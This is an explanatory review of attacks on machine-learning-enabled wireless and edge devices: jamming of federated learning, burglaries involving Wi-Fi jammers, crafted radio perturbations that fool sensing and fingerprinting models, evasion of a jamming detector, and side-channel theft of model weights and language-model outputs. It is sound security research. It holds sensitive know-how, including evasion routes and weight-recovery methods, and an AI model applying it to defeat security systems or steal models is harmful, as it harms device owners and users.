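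The damage also depends on which device the attacker jams. Shi and Sagduyu (2022), in *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, simulated ten sensors training a shared model to classify radio signals. Without jamming, the model was 94.4% accurate. Blocking one sensor's uploads lowered this to 84.8% in the worst case, because the server lost data that the other sensors didn't have. Blocking one sensor's downloads lowered it to 63.1% in the worst case. That sensor kept training from its own old model and sending back the result, which the server averaged equally with the others. But blocking downloads to a different sensor resulted in 96.2% accuracy, slightly better than with no attack, so an attacker who picks a device at random may achieve nothing.

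Lost updates do more harm when devices have different data. *Partially-Observable Transmission Control for UAV-Enabled Federated Learning in IoT Networks* (2026) gave each device a very different selection of images. The shared model reached about 60% accuracy over a perfect channel, but about 50%, 38% and 28% under three ways of managing a channel that lost packets. A doorbell fleet could have the same problem if only a few doorbells record snow.

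In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 vehicles that learned to recognise malicious messages and exchanged models with their neighbours, without a server. Average accuracy was 0.80 without jamming, 0.74 when an attacker cut off the 50 best-performing vehicles and 0.68 when every link was cut. The last figure is what the vehicles achieved by learning alone. Jamming could take away only the benefit of cooperation, because it blocks updates and cannot send false ones as a hijacked device can. The worst-performing vehicle's accuracy fell further, from 0.70 to 0.47.

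### Burglars with jammers

US police and prosecutors reported Wi-Fi jammers in several burglary investigations in 2025 and 2026. In some cases they recovered a device, and in others they inferred that one had been used from what the cameras recorded.

Fairfax County Police Department's *Organized Crew Charged Following Kingstowne Burglary* (2025) says Virginia detectives recovered phone and Wi-Fi jammers along with property believed to come from a burgled home. LAPD's *Commercial Crimes Division's Major Theft Task Force Arrest "Cleaning Service" Burglary Crew* (2025) reports that Los Angeles police found jammers in the apartment and vehicles of two women they arrested for grand theft. The women allegedly got into homes through fake profiles on a cleaning-service app, so finding the jammers does not show that they used them in the thefts. In a Wisconsin case, FindLaw reports that officers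 found "devices consistent with Wi‑Fi jammers" in a car.

Three men pleaded guilty to burglary charges in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, in August 2025 after an investigation of 43 break-ins. District Attorney Marian Ryan said that they used technology including Wi-Fi jammers, according to the Hopkinton Independent's *Trio convicted in connection with burglaries targeting South Asian homeowners in region* (2025). The pleas establish the burglaries, but the claim about jammers rests on Ryan's statement.

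Ryan's office later charged three other men with conspiracy over five break-ins in June and July 2025. In a statement printed in Wilmington Apple's *Wilmington Police Assist In Investigation That Leads To Indictments For Break-Ins* (2026), the office alleges that jammers disabled the victims' security systems. On 1 March 2026, about eight months after the break-ins, investigators at a rental property near Baltimore found jammers "consistent with those used".

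Investigators in Los Angeles County recovered a jammer from the vehicles of three suspects arrested in May 2026, according to Fox News' *String of burglaries rocking LA residential area committed by South American gangs*. Prosecutors charged each suspect with one count of residential burglary, the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office reports in *Seven Charged in Series of Residential Burglaries Throughout Los Angeles County* (2026). In a separate case announced at the same time, a homeowner saw an intruder on a surveillance camera, locked himself in a bathroom and called the police.

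In other cases, jamming is only suspected. In Bellaire, Texas, a camera recorded three people approaching with a backpack that police said "likely" held a jammer. KPRC's *High-tech thieves use Wi-Fi jammer to disrupt Bellaire home security cameras* (2025) reports that the video continued but became too fuzzy to help identify them. Police near Pittsburgh said jammed doorbell cameras hampered their investigation of a series of car break-ins, according to CBS News' *Vehicle break-ins across Pittsburgh area linked as suspects jam doorbell cameras*, which mentions no recovered device.

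None of the charges in these cases is specifically for jamming, although the Virginia charge of possessing burglary tools may cover the jammers. The cases also can't show how often jamming works, since police are most likely to find a jammer when they have already caught its owner. No one reported in any of these cases that a camera's model mistook a burglar for something else. The alleged attacks cut or degraded a link, which is different from deceiving a model with a crafted radio signal.

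### Keeping the alarm working

Police usually recommend using cables. Fairfax County detectives advise homeowners to hard-wire their cameras where possible, and Los Angeles County Sheriff Robert Luna gave similar advice in FOX LA's *High-tech burglary rings target SoCal homes*. A cable protects the alert only if the jammer can't reach the rest of the alert's path, and burglars can cut cables. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office alleges in *International Burglary Ring Charged in Jewelry Store Heists* (2025) that a crew used signal jammers at a jewellery shop and also cut utility lines and fibre-optic cables. Prosecutors say this disabled emergency-call and internet service to more than a million homes and hospitals. The defendants pleaded not guilty.

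Recording to a memory card preserves the evidence when the link fails, but it doesn't warn anyone, and a burglar can take the camera with the card inside. An on-device model can give a warning without the network by setting off a siren wired to the camera. A second camera farther away may also escape the jamming, as the one by the Connecticut pool apparently did.

Frequency hopping makes a radio link harder to jam. The sender and receiver switch channels in a pattern they both know, so a jammer that covers only some channels misses part of the transmission. *Ultra-CAN* (Caruso, Siino and Morabito, 2026) modelled a drone link that hopped among eight channels. A jammer sweeping the channels blindly hit about one transmission in eight. Against a jammer that covered a quarter of the band, hopping added 6–9 dB of protection. In free space, a jammer of the same power would have to be two to three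 times closer to offset this.

Hopping gives no such advantage against a jammer that covers the whole band, and a fast enough reactive jammer can follow the hops. Hopping also uses more of the radio spectrum, which is a problem for video. The owner of an ordinary Wi-Fi camera can't simply switch it on, because both ends of the link have to support it.

The remaining option is to alert the owner when the camera goes silent. The camera sends a short message at regular intervals, and a server outside the house raises an alarm if several in a row fail to arrive. With a message every 30 seconds and an alarm after three misses, the owner would be alerted within about a minute and a half. Ordinary network failures can also set off the alarm, and they come in groups. A router that restarts, for example, can cut off every camera in the house for minutes. False alarms would be rarer if messages failed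 independently. At a 1% failure rate, three particular messages in a row would then all fail one time in a million, or about once a year at 2,880 messages a day. Owners who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them. Waiting longer before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but gives a burglar more time.

Short messages may also survive jamming that ruins the video, as the leftover capacity in the Wi-Fi measurements suggests. The server therefore needs to check both that the camera is still connected and that usable frames are arriving. This is harder for a battery-powered doorbell that sends video only when something moves, because long gaps between frames are normal.

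## Can a crafted radio signal fool a model that reads radio signals?

If a model takes radio measurements as its input, an attacker could make it give a wrong answer by sending a signal with the right shape. This signal could be weaker than a jammer's, which drowns out the wanted signal, and could leave the link working.

### Models that take radio as input

Some models use recent measurements of radio energy to predict whether a channel is free, so that a sensor can transmit without colliding with other users. Others recognise a device by the slight distortions its transmitter leaves in everything it sends, which differ between devices because no two oscillators or amplifiers are exactly alike. Feng and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *To See or Not to See*, describe this technique, called radio fingerprinting, as a lighter alternative to cryptographic authentication for devices with little power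 or storage. They also found that few studies of it considered spoofing.

Wi-Fi sensing models use channel state information (CSI), a receiver's measurement of how each frequency in a signal changed between the transmitter and the receiver. A person moving through a room changes how the signal reflects, so a model can learn to tell walking from falling. Some jamming detectors also use CSI, because a jammer's energy disturbs it. In experimental radio links, neural networks decode the signal itself.

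A wrong output can keep a sensor silent, let a stranger's device onto the network, miss a fall or hide an attack.

### From a calculated change to a transmitted one

With one attacker and one antenna at each end, the received signal is:

y = h·x + g·d + n

Here x is the wanted signal, d is the attacker's signal and n is noise. The channels h and g describe how distance, walls and reflections change each signal's strength and phase (its position within the wave's cycle) before it reaches the receiver. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer version of the equation with several attackers and antennas. Plain jamming makes g·d so large that the receiver can't recover x. A crafted attack keeps g·d small and shapes it to change the model's output, like an adversarial perturbation in an image.

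Researchers can test the idea digitally by adding the change directly to the numbers that enter the model. An attacker outside the device has to produce that change by transmitting a signal, which the channel multiplies by a factor g on the way to the receiver. If a change D at the receiver would fool the model, the attacker must transmit D/g, usually without knowing g. If the attacker's estimate of the phase is wrong by an angle a, only a fraction cos a of the signal acts in the intended direction. That fraction is half at 60° and zero at 90°, and at 180° the signal acts in the opposite direction. On 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi, an error of about 6 cm in the length of the signal's path is enough to reverse it completely.

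Many studies have avoided this difficulty. Jiang and colleagues compare their own study with 17 related ones, only four of which modelled the attacker's channel.

Timing is also hard. The perturbation has to line up with the part of the signal that the model uses, and g changes as people move. More transmit power makes up for some of these errors, but it also damages the link and makes the attack easier to notice.

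### Learning when to jam

An early study of these attacks, *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019), avoided most of the problem by relying on timing instead of a precise waveform. It simulated an IoT transmitter that shared a channel with another user. In each time slot, the transmitter sensed the channel, and its neural network used the ten latest readings to predict whether the channel was free. If the network predicted that it was, the transmitter sent data and waited for the receiver to acknowledge them.

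The attacker could not submit inputs to this network or read its outputs, as someone can with an online image classifier. The attacker's antenna picked up different signal levels than the transmitter's antenna did. But the attacker could detect whether an acknowledgement followed each transmission, and used 1,000 observations to train a second network to predict which transmissions would succeed.

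Jamming only those transmissions cut throughput from 96.43% of the ideal to 22.70%. Transmitting during the short sensing phase instead cut it to 8.04%, because the victim's model classified 92% of free slots as busy and the victim's transmitter stayed silent. If sending data takes nine times as long as sensing, attacking the sensing phase uses about 89% less energy than jamming the data.

The attacker could also corrupt retraining. The transmitter collected new examples by labelling a slot "busy" whenever no acknowledgement arrived. The attacker created false labels by jamming while the transmitter gathered 1,000 of these examples, and throughput with the retrained network was 46.40%. The attacker could then stop transmitting, because the false labels had already changed the network's weights.

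In the simulation, the attacker had the same power as the transmitter and was equally far from the receiver. With noise power set to 1, each signal arrived with power 10. The receiver needed the ratio of the wanted signal to everything else to be at least 3, and the attacker's signal lowered it from 10 to 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.9. When the attacker doesn't know the channel, an attack that depends on when to transmit should work much better than one that depends on exact phase, although this study did not test it with real radios.

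Sagduyu and colleagues proposed a defence in which the transmitter sometimes does the opposite of what its model recommends, so that the attacker learns from misleading examples. They tested it against an attacker that imitated a higher-priority user and had cut throughput from 79.62% to 11.92%. Making the wrong choice in 22% of high-confidence cases raised throughput to 32.31%. Rates of 21% and 23% raised it to only about 26%, so part of the best result was probably luck.

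### Hiding movement from Wi-Fi

The strongest over-the-air result of 2026 comes from a privacy paper, *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a home router to stop other devices from using its signals to work out what people are doing.

Each Wi-Fi packet begins with a preamble, x, that the receiver already knows. The receiver divides the signal it received, y, by x to estimate the channel, h. This estimate is the channel state information (CSI) that the sensing model reads. If the router secretly sends x + d instead, the same division gives h(1 + d/x), ignoring noise, and the model receives false CSI. The router leaves the data after the preamble unchanged, but the receiver uses the false CSI to decode them, so too strong a perturbation ruins the connection.

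The router in this scheme has no information about which model it is attacking or when that model's input begins and ends. The researchers trained a substitute model and computed perturbations against it, then trained a small generator to imitate those perturbations using only the most recent CSI. The generator produced each perturbation in 0.6 milliseconds, which is fast enough because at 5 GHz the channel stays roughly constant for 20 milliseconds when someone moves at 1.5 metres per second.

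In real-time tests with software-defined radios, which generate signals under software control, a perturbation 4 dB weaker than the preamble cut the model's accuracy by more than half, while the receiver still decoded 99.7% of packets. At 2 dB below the preamble, the model did no better than guessing. In a separate test on recorded signals, a perturbation at −3 dB reduced one model's accuracy on falls almost to zero but had much less effect on running. Average accuracy could therefore hide a failure to recognize falls, which is the failure that matters most in a fall alarm.

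These results show that a transmitted perturbation can defeat a sensing model, but they don't show that a neighbour could do it. The router controls the wanted signal, so d travels through the same channel as x and is already synchronised with it. A separate transmitter would have to estimate g and match the timing of the router's packets. The perturbation was also fairly strong, at −4 dB, or about 40% of the preamble's power. Ordinary Wi-Fi chips don't let their owners alter the preamble, so Kim and colleagues hope manufacturers will add that ability.

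### Passing for another device

Tests on transmitter identification have used real signals, but some have not used real attacks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded signals from 20 devices that used LoRa, the radio technology behind LoRaWAN. They divided the devices into two groups of ten, one for the attacker to practise on and one for the victim's model to identify.

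An attacker has no time to compute a new perturbation for each packet, so the team looked for one that worked on every packet. They computed it using the practice devices and a different type of neural network from the victim's. At −18 dB, or about 1.6% of the signal's power, it made the victim's model misidentify 81.7% of packets. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect.

That test accounted for some of the timing problem. A LoRa packet starts with a known pattern repeated eight times, and each copy lasted about a millisecond at the settings used. The attacker needs the first two copies to synchronise, so the researchers left them unperturbed and added a further delay of up to a millisecond. In a related test, an unsynchronised perturbation worked less well.

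But the attack was still digital, because Ma and colleagues added the perturbation to a processed picture of the signal just before it entered the model. The processing is meant to remove the channel's effects, and they didn't show that any transmitted signal would produce the required change in the picture.

An attacker may be able to fool a model with ordinary frames, without adding a perturbation. In *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), an attacker's radio about 2 metres from an access point sent ordinary frames in the format used by four authorised devices. When the frames were identical to those in the training data, the fingerprinting model attributed 98.06% of them to one authorised device. When their contents were random, the most common label accounted for 48.03% of them.

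The model could answer only with one of the four authorised devices, so it was bound to misidentify any other device as one of them. More worryingly, its confidence in these wrong answers was usually high. When the researchers rejected any answer with a confidence below 0.95, this excluded only 5% of the attacker's frames in one condition and 21% in the other. They concluded that the model had learned features of the room and the frames along with the transmitters' distortions. Processing the signals to isolate the hardware features would address that cause.

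The study also reports a success rate of 95.96% for replaying recorded signals. This figure seems less reliable because the study appears to have tested the model directly on the attacker's recordings, whereas a real replay would add distortions from the attacker's own transmitter.

### Attacks on learned radio links

A learned radio link replaces the separately designed encoding and decoding steps of a conventional link with neural networks at both ends that are trained together. Jiang and colleagues simulated an attack on such a link by four attackers with 16 antennas each. One neural network set the attackers' power, and another generated perturbations to suit the current channel. Their method caused more decoding errors than five alternatives and changed the received waveform less. It assumed that the attackers were synchronised and had detailed information about the channel, so the simulation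 tested the worst case.

*GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack generator that needs no information about the target. It also outperformed earlier attacks, but again only in simulation, on three types of channel.

Testing the security of learned 5G receivers may require attacks designed for them. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) examines a receiver that includes error correction, in a model of a phone's link to a base station. Attack methods from image recognition did not transfer directly, and adapting the attacker's loss function to the receiver produced up to 10,000 times as many block errors as a standard attack. A low error rate under an image-style attack is therefore poor evidence that a learned receiver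 is secure. However, the link model adds the perturbation at the receiver's antennas, so the limit on the perturbation's power applies after any transmission losses. The results don't show that a distant transmitter could cause as many errors.

### A jamming detector under attack

To get past a model that detects jamming, an attacker's signal has to look harmless to the model while still disrupting the link. In *CITADEL*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) built a jamming detector for factory sensors and tested it against ordinary jamming and attempts to evade detection.

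Their detector works in two stages. Five small sensor nodes measure CSI about four times a second. Each node runs a model with only 1,362 parameters on windows of 32 consecutive packets, which cover about 8 seconds. This first stage takes 9.4 milliseconds to decide whether a window looks suspicious. It sends all the known jamming and 8.6% of harmless windows to the second stage, which runs on a more powerful computer nearby.

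The second stage classifies the window as harmless or as constant, sweeping or pulsed jamming. It also makes three checks for unfamiliar signals:

- It reconstructs the window with a model trained on familiar data and measures how much the classification changes.
- It measures how confident the classifier is.
- It measures how far the window's internal features are from those of known examples.

The detector averages the three scores with equal weight. An attacker therefore can't succeed by suppressing only the most influential one.

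The researchers trained it on six types of jamming, made by combining three timing patterns with two waveforms, each at three power levels. It detected every window containing these attacks. They left 15 other combinations out of training, and the second stage flagged 97.1% of windows containing those as unfamiliar. It assigned most of the rest to a known type of jamming, which still raises an alarm. Including those windows raises the average detection rate across the 15 combinations to about 99.7%. Detection was worst for a bursting signal with a triangular waveform, where 5% of windows were classified as harmless.

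False alarms affected 0.4% of harmless windows, which would mean almost 1,400 a day for a node that produces a new window every quarter of a second. Many would belong to the same event, because consecutive windows share 31 of their 32 packets. An operator would probably still want several suspicious windows before stopping a machine.

For the evasion tests, the researchers altered CSI recorded during jamming to make it look harmless. The largest change they allowed was 0.10 standard deviations for each measurement, or about 1 dB in strength and 10° in phase. In summary, they report that gradient attacks evaded detection less than 2% of the time, and that Magmaw, the strongest published generator of CSI attacks, did so less than 5% of the time on average. The individual results vary much more.

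| Attack | Budget | Windows that evaded the whole detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack with full knowledge of the models | 0.10 | 0.57% in the worst case |
| Attack computed on substitute models | 0.10 | 0.37% on average with the strongest substitute, 1.95% on the worst type |
| Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries per window | 0.10 | 11.7% on the worst type, 4.4% on sweeping jamming |
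| Magmaw | 0.05 | 4.2% on average, 16.3% on sweeping jamming |
| Magmaw | 0.10 | 57.9% on sweeping jamming |

Magmaw's 4.2% is an average of one high figure, for sweeping jamming, and three below 0.5%, so a real attacker would choose sweeping jamming. Other detectors did worse. When the team rebuilt JamShield to use CSI, Magmaw evaded it 92.3% of the time at the 0.05 budget.

Most of Magmaw's success came from stopping the first stage from forwarding suspicious windows. Bouferroum and colleagues call this a computational shortcut rather than a security breach, because a signal too weak to trigger the first stage should also be too weak to harm the link. Their tests don't show this, because they changed recorded measurements and had no working link on which to check whether the jamming still did damage. And when the first stage doesn't forward a window, the second stage has no chance to detect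 the jamming in it.

A factory with enough computing power could close this route by sending every window to the second stage. Doing so barely changed detection of ordinary jamming, but it requires about ten times as much analysis. Some attacks would still succeed, since at the 0.10 budget Magmaw got 18.5% of windows from one unseen type of jamming past the second stage.

A jammer also has to evade the detector for as long as it transmits. If each window independently had a 57.9% chance of escaping detection, ten windows would all escape only about 0.4% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because a signal that fools the detector once may well do so again.

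### What the constraints leave untested

Bouferroum and colleagues restricted the perturbations to changes they considered physically possible. Each frequency had a power limit, and the changes had to be smooth over time and across neighbouring frequencies. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) applies similar constraints to attacks on models that recognise people and their activities. These constraints make a digital test more realistic by excluding changes that no radio could cause.

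But an attacker who meets these conditions may still be unable to produce the perturbation. The team transmitted real jamming but no adversarial waveforms, and they argue that real transmission would make evasion harder. That is likely for these perturbations, because the attacker would have to time them correctly without knowing the channel. The budget is also unrealistic, because an attacker can choose the jammer's entire waveform and has no reason to keep it within a tenth of a standard deviation of one that the researchers recorded. The 15 unseen attacks include larger differences, but nobody optimised them to avoid detection. A fuller test would let a second radio adjust its waveform freely while the researchers measured both the alarms and the damage to the link.

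The experiment also covered only one jammer model, one room and one 20 MHz channel. A factory has more metal, movement and interference, so each new site would need its own calibration. Bursts shorter than 100 milliseconds may go undetected because the nodes take only four measurements a second.

The main tests exclude attackers who tamper with a sensor, although the study assumes that the sensors are within an attacker's reach. They also exclude attempts to cause false alarms, on the grounds that a system can limit how many alerts it sends. Such a limit could cause a real attack to be missed among the false alarms.

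The tests assume that nobody can forge CSI or take over the connection between the two stages. In an appendix, an attacker who controls that connection evaded the second stage 93.7% of the time by replaying old measurements, and every time by combining methods. The proposed protections are ordinary network security measures. The two ends authenticate each other, and each window carries a one-time number that exposes a replay.

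## What do a device's emissions, power use and timing reveal about its model and its user?

A side-channel attacker only measures a device while it works normally. Unlike a radio attacker, they don't have to transmit a signal that a detector could find. The device's emissions, power use and timing depend on the numbers it is processing, which include the model's weights and whatever the user has just typed, said or shown to it. An attacker who can read the weights from unprotected storage doesn't need a side channel to steal the model, so side channels matter most for model theft when the manufacturer has locked the storage.

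### Why circuits leak

A chip represents each bit as a voltage. To change a bit, transistors switch and draw a small current, and the changing current creates a magnetic field that a coil near the chip can pick up. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real, 2021) traces physical side channels to this switching. Different numbers switch different transistors, so the signal from a multiplication varies slightly with the input and the weight.

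Attackers usually predict the strength of the signal by counting bits. The Hamming weight, the number of 1s in a value's binary form, is a good predictor when a chip resets its wires to 0 before loading each value. Loading 15 (1111) then changes four wires, while loading 8 (1000) changes only one. The Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between two values, suits a chip that writes a new result over an old one. Replacing 5 (0101) with 6 (0110), for example, flips two bits.

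Timing leaks information because some operations take longer than others, and because software often runs a different sequence of instructions for different inputs.

### What one recording shows

Researchers call a recording of a device's emissions or power use over time a trace. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, recorded traces from an 8-bit microcontroller by opening the chip's package and placing a small electromagnetic probe next to it. Their attack became known as CSI NN. (The letters have nothing to do with the channel state information of Wi-Fi.)

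Some of the network's structure was visible without any statistics. The team could identify the activation function, the step that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output, by how long it took. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, averaged about 6 microseconds, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, averaged about 814. The sigmoid and tanh functions had similar averages of 189 and 185 microseconds, but their times varied with the input in different ways. The team could also count the neurons by eye, because multiplications and activation functions left different patterns in the trace.

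Larger processors also leak the structure of the networks they run. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, put a $3 magnetic sensor on a graphics card's power cable and recovered the detailed layout of the network running on it. This works because the network computes its layers one after another, so each layer produces its own stretch of signal. Learning the layout moves an attacker from black-box to gray-box knowledge, and most attempts to recover weights start with that knowledge.

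Simple power and timing analysis can sometimes recover both the parameters and the inputs of a neural network, as *Leaky Nets* (2021) describes for networks on microcontrollers. Correlation analysis is more general and also works when the signal is too noisy to read directly.

### Guessing a weight

Suppose a device multiplies an input that the attacker knows by a weight that the attacker wants. Correlation analysis finds the weight in five steps:

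1. Run the device on many known inputs and record a trace for each.
2. List the values that the weight could have.
3. For each candidate, calculate the product with every input and predict how strongly it would leak.
4. Compare each set of predictions with what the probe measured at the moment of the multiplication.
5. Keep the candidate whose predictions match best.

The usual measure of a match is Pearson's correlation coefficient. With p for the predictions, m for the measurements, and p̄ and m̄ for their averages, it is:

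r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

The result is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It doesn't depend on the scale of the measurements, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many millivolts one bit produces.

In this toy example, the secret weight is 3 and the leakage follows the number of 1s in the binary product of the weight and the input. The attacker supplies the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 and gets four slightly noisy readings. Each of the last three columns covers one candidate weight, giving the predicted number of 1s and the product in binary.

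| Input | Reading | Weight 3 | Weight 5 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 (11) | 2 (101) | 2 (110) |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2 (1001) | 4 (1111) | 2 (10010) |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4 (1111) | 3 (11001) | 4 (11110) |
| 7 | 3.0 | 3 (10101) | 3 (100011) | 3 (101010) |
| Correlation with the readings | | 0.996 | −0.08 | 0.996 |

The readings rule out 5 but cannot distinguish 3 from 6, because doubling a number in binary only adds a 0 at the end and leaves the count of 1s unchanged. 12 and 24 would give the same readings too.

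Real networks often break this tie because they add each product to a running total. If the total before this multiplication was 1, weight 3 would give new totals of 4, 10, 16 and 22, which contain 1, 2, 1 and 3 ones in binary. Weight 6 would give 7, 19, 31 and 43, which contain 3, 3, 5 and 4, so the two candidates would produce quite different signals. The first weight in a sum has no earlier total to break the tie, and later researchers have found that it can be recovered less reliably by itself.

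The method is powerful because it recovers the weights one at a time. A network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each has 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, but an attacker who can isolate each multiplication needs to test only 256 candidates per weight, or 256,000 in total. Most of the effort goes into measurement. A chip does many things at once, so the correct guess may correlate only weakly with the signal. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so a correlation one-tenth as strong requires about a hundred times as many traces.

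### Weights from a microcontroller

Batina and colleagues used this method on their 8-bit chip. They assumed that each weight lay between −5 and 5 and estimated it to two decimal places, which left about 1,000 candidates. Each test used 1,000 traces.

Small errors mattered less than they would in an attack on encryption, where a key with one wrong bit is useless. In one test, the attack recovered 0.890625 when the true weight was 0.89. A copied network with errors of that size would probably behave much like the original.

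After recovering a layer's weights, the attacker can calculate its outputs, which are the next layer's inputs, and then recover that layer's weights from the same traces. To find where one layer ended, Batina and colleagues tested whether a neuron's multiplications matched the network's inputs or the outputs of neurons they had already recovered. They repeated the attack on an 84 MHz 32-bit ARM processor, a type common in IoT devices. This took twice as many measurements, which added about 20 seconds.

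The networks were very small, and one had three hidden layers of six, five and five neurons. Their software also did the multiplications one at a time, so each appeared at a separate point in the trace.

### Weights from graphics processors

A graphics processor performs many multiplications at once, so their signals overlap. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to recover a model's weights from a graphics processor through a physical side channel. They attacked the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, two small Nvidia computers that companies use to run models in products such as cameras and drones.

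It was difficult to find where in the trace the processor used a particular weight. The researchers worked out the order of the additions from Nvidia's compiled software. They then ran a network of the same layout on an identical board, varied one weight and kept the others fixed. They compared the traces with and without the variation using a statistical test that produces a t-score. Scores above 4.5, which are conventionally taken as a sign of leakage, marked the points where the processor was using that weight. To get close enough to measure, they removed the heatsink, cooled the board with a fan and placed the probe between two capacitors.

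On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image model. This took up to 20 million traces, which they collected in 10 days. Collecting that many from Google's Nest Doorbell, which runs 7.5 inferences a second, would take about a month. Each 16-bit weight then took six minutes to compute, so a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. Horvath and colleagues judged that they lacked the resources to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state could do it.

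The attack needed only known inputs to recover the 16-bit weights, although a later survey, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), lists the ability to feed in chosen inputs among its requirements. Choosing the inputs helps with 8-bit weights, which are common on small devices. The processor often combines four of these weights in one instruction, so the attacker has to guess all four together, with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possibilities. Setting three of the four inputs to 0 removes three weights from the sum and leaves 256 possibilities.

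An attacker can easily set the inputs to a network's first layer to 0, but this is hard in deeper layers, where the inputs are the outputs of earlier layers. On the Orin Nano, the team recovered 316 weights, all from one layer. An attacker who can only control what a camera sees may not know the exact pixel values that reach the network. The attack is more plausible on a device that the attacker owns and can supply with images directly.

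Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. An owner can do this for a robot in a locked factory, but it is much harder for a doorbell, which visitors need to reach.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the parts of newer Nvidia processors that multiply small matrices very quickly. *BarraCUDA* had attacked only the general-purpose cores. The *Kraken* attack again targeted a Jetson Orin Nano, with the probe close to the exposed chip, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network.

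*Kraken* predicts the signal more accurately than earlier attacks did. A Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. Earlier attacks predicted the leakage from only one of the results and treated the rest as noise, whereas *Kraken* adds up the predictions for all 16. It can also combine measurements from several moments in the same trace when the processor reuses the weight. For one weight, combining three moments reduced the number of traces needed to just over 10,000.

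The paper gives averages of both 100,000 and 300,000 traces without combining moments, and contrasts them with the millions that *BarraCUDA* required. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the millions were for 16-bit weights on the older board. *BarraCUDA* needed about 300,000 traces on average for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano. The later attack did succeed on a harder target running at a higher clock speed. It also relied on inputs with three of every four values set to 0.

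### A metre away, through glass

*Kraken* also reports an experiment at a distance, separate from the recovery of the 288 weights. The target was a desktop graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 4090, running a small language model. The antenna was up to 100 centimetres away, with a sheet of glass in between at the greatest distance. The researchers could count the words or word fragments the model generated, because each required another pass through the network, which left a visible block in the signal.

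Horvath and colleagues also found leakage from the weights. In each of three groups of weights, they assumed that the attacker knew the first seven and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one group, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They call exploiting this leakage "not yet practical", which seems right, since the attack recovered only one of the three weights even when given the preceding seven in each group.

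| Attack | Target | What it recovered | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI NN | Microcontrollers | Weights in small networks, to about two decimal places | About 1,000 per test on the 8-bit chip |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters in two layers | Up to 20 million |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, general-purpose cores | 316 weights in one layer | Up to 3 million |
| Kraken, close to the chip | Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | All 288 weights in one layer | 100,000–300,000 on average |
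| Kraken, 100 cm away | Desktop RTX 4090 | One of three weights, with seven others known in each group | 2 million |

None of the attacks on graphics processors recovered a complete working model, but an attacker may not always need one. If a company has adapted a public model by training a small set of additional weights, the attacker needs to steal only those weights and can download the rest. *Kraken* makes this point about language models but does not extract such weights.

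### Recovering what the user gave the model

Correlation analysis also works in reverse. If the weights are public or already stolen, the attacker knows them and can guess the input instead.

A private input may pass through the device only once, so the attacker can't average over thousands of traces. Batina and colleagues instead divided a single trace into segments. A network's first layer multiplies each input value by many weights, and each multiplication gives another measurement of that value. The researchers needed at least 20 multiplications to recover a value reliably, and said that the attack suits networks with 40 or more neurons in the first layer. That is a low requirement, so a wearable running a well-known model could reveal a medical reading from one inference if someone had a probe on its chip at the time.

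Zhuoran Liu and colleagues introduced ScaAR in 2025. It also targets user inputs, which it recovers from the electromagnetic emissions of neural networks on edge devices. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues describe ScaAR as a generic attack on privacy, in contrast to earlier work on stealing models. They themselves study whether emissions can reveal the words of a conversation.

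The experiment used a small version of Meta's Llama language model running on a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the Llama model condenses the text so far into a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a large table of weights to score each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, then uses the scores to pick the next token. That multiplication took about 22.5 milliseconds, long enough to leave a detailed trace.

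The researchers collected 120,750 traces while the model produced 50 known words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". They turned the traces into pictures of signal strength by time and frequency, and trained an ordinary image classifier to recognise the word directly, instead of guessing the values one by one. The classifier correctly identified 97.2% of the test traces, compared with 2% for random guessing. With only 250 training traces per word, accuracy was 89.0%.

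A classifier trained on 50 words can output only those 50. When the team gave it traces of other medical words, it often remained confident in its wrong answers. They argue that an attacker could infer from this confidence that the conversation is about health.

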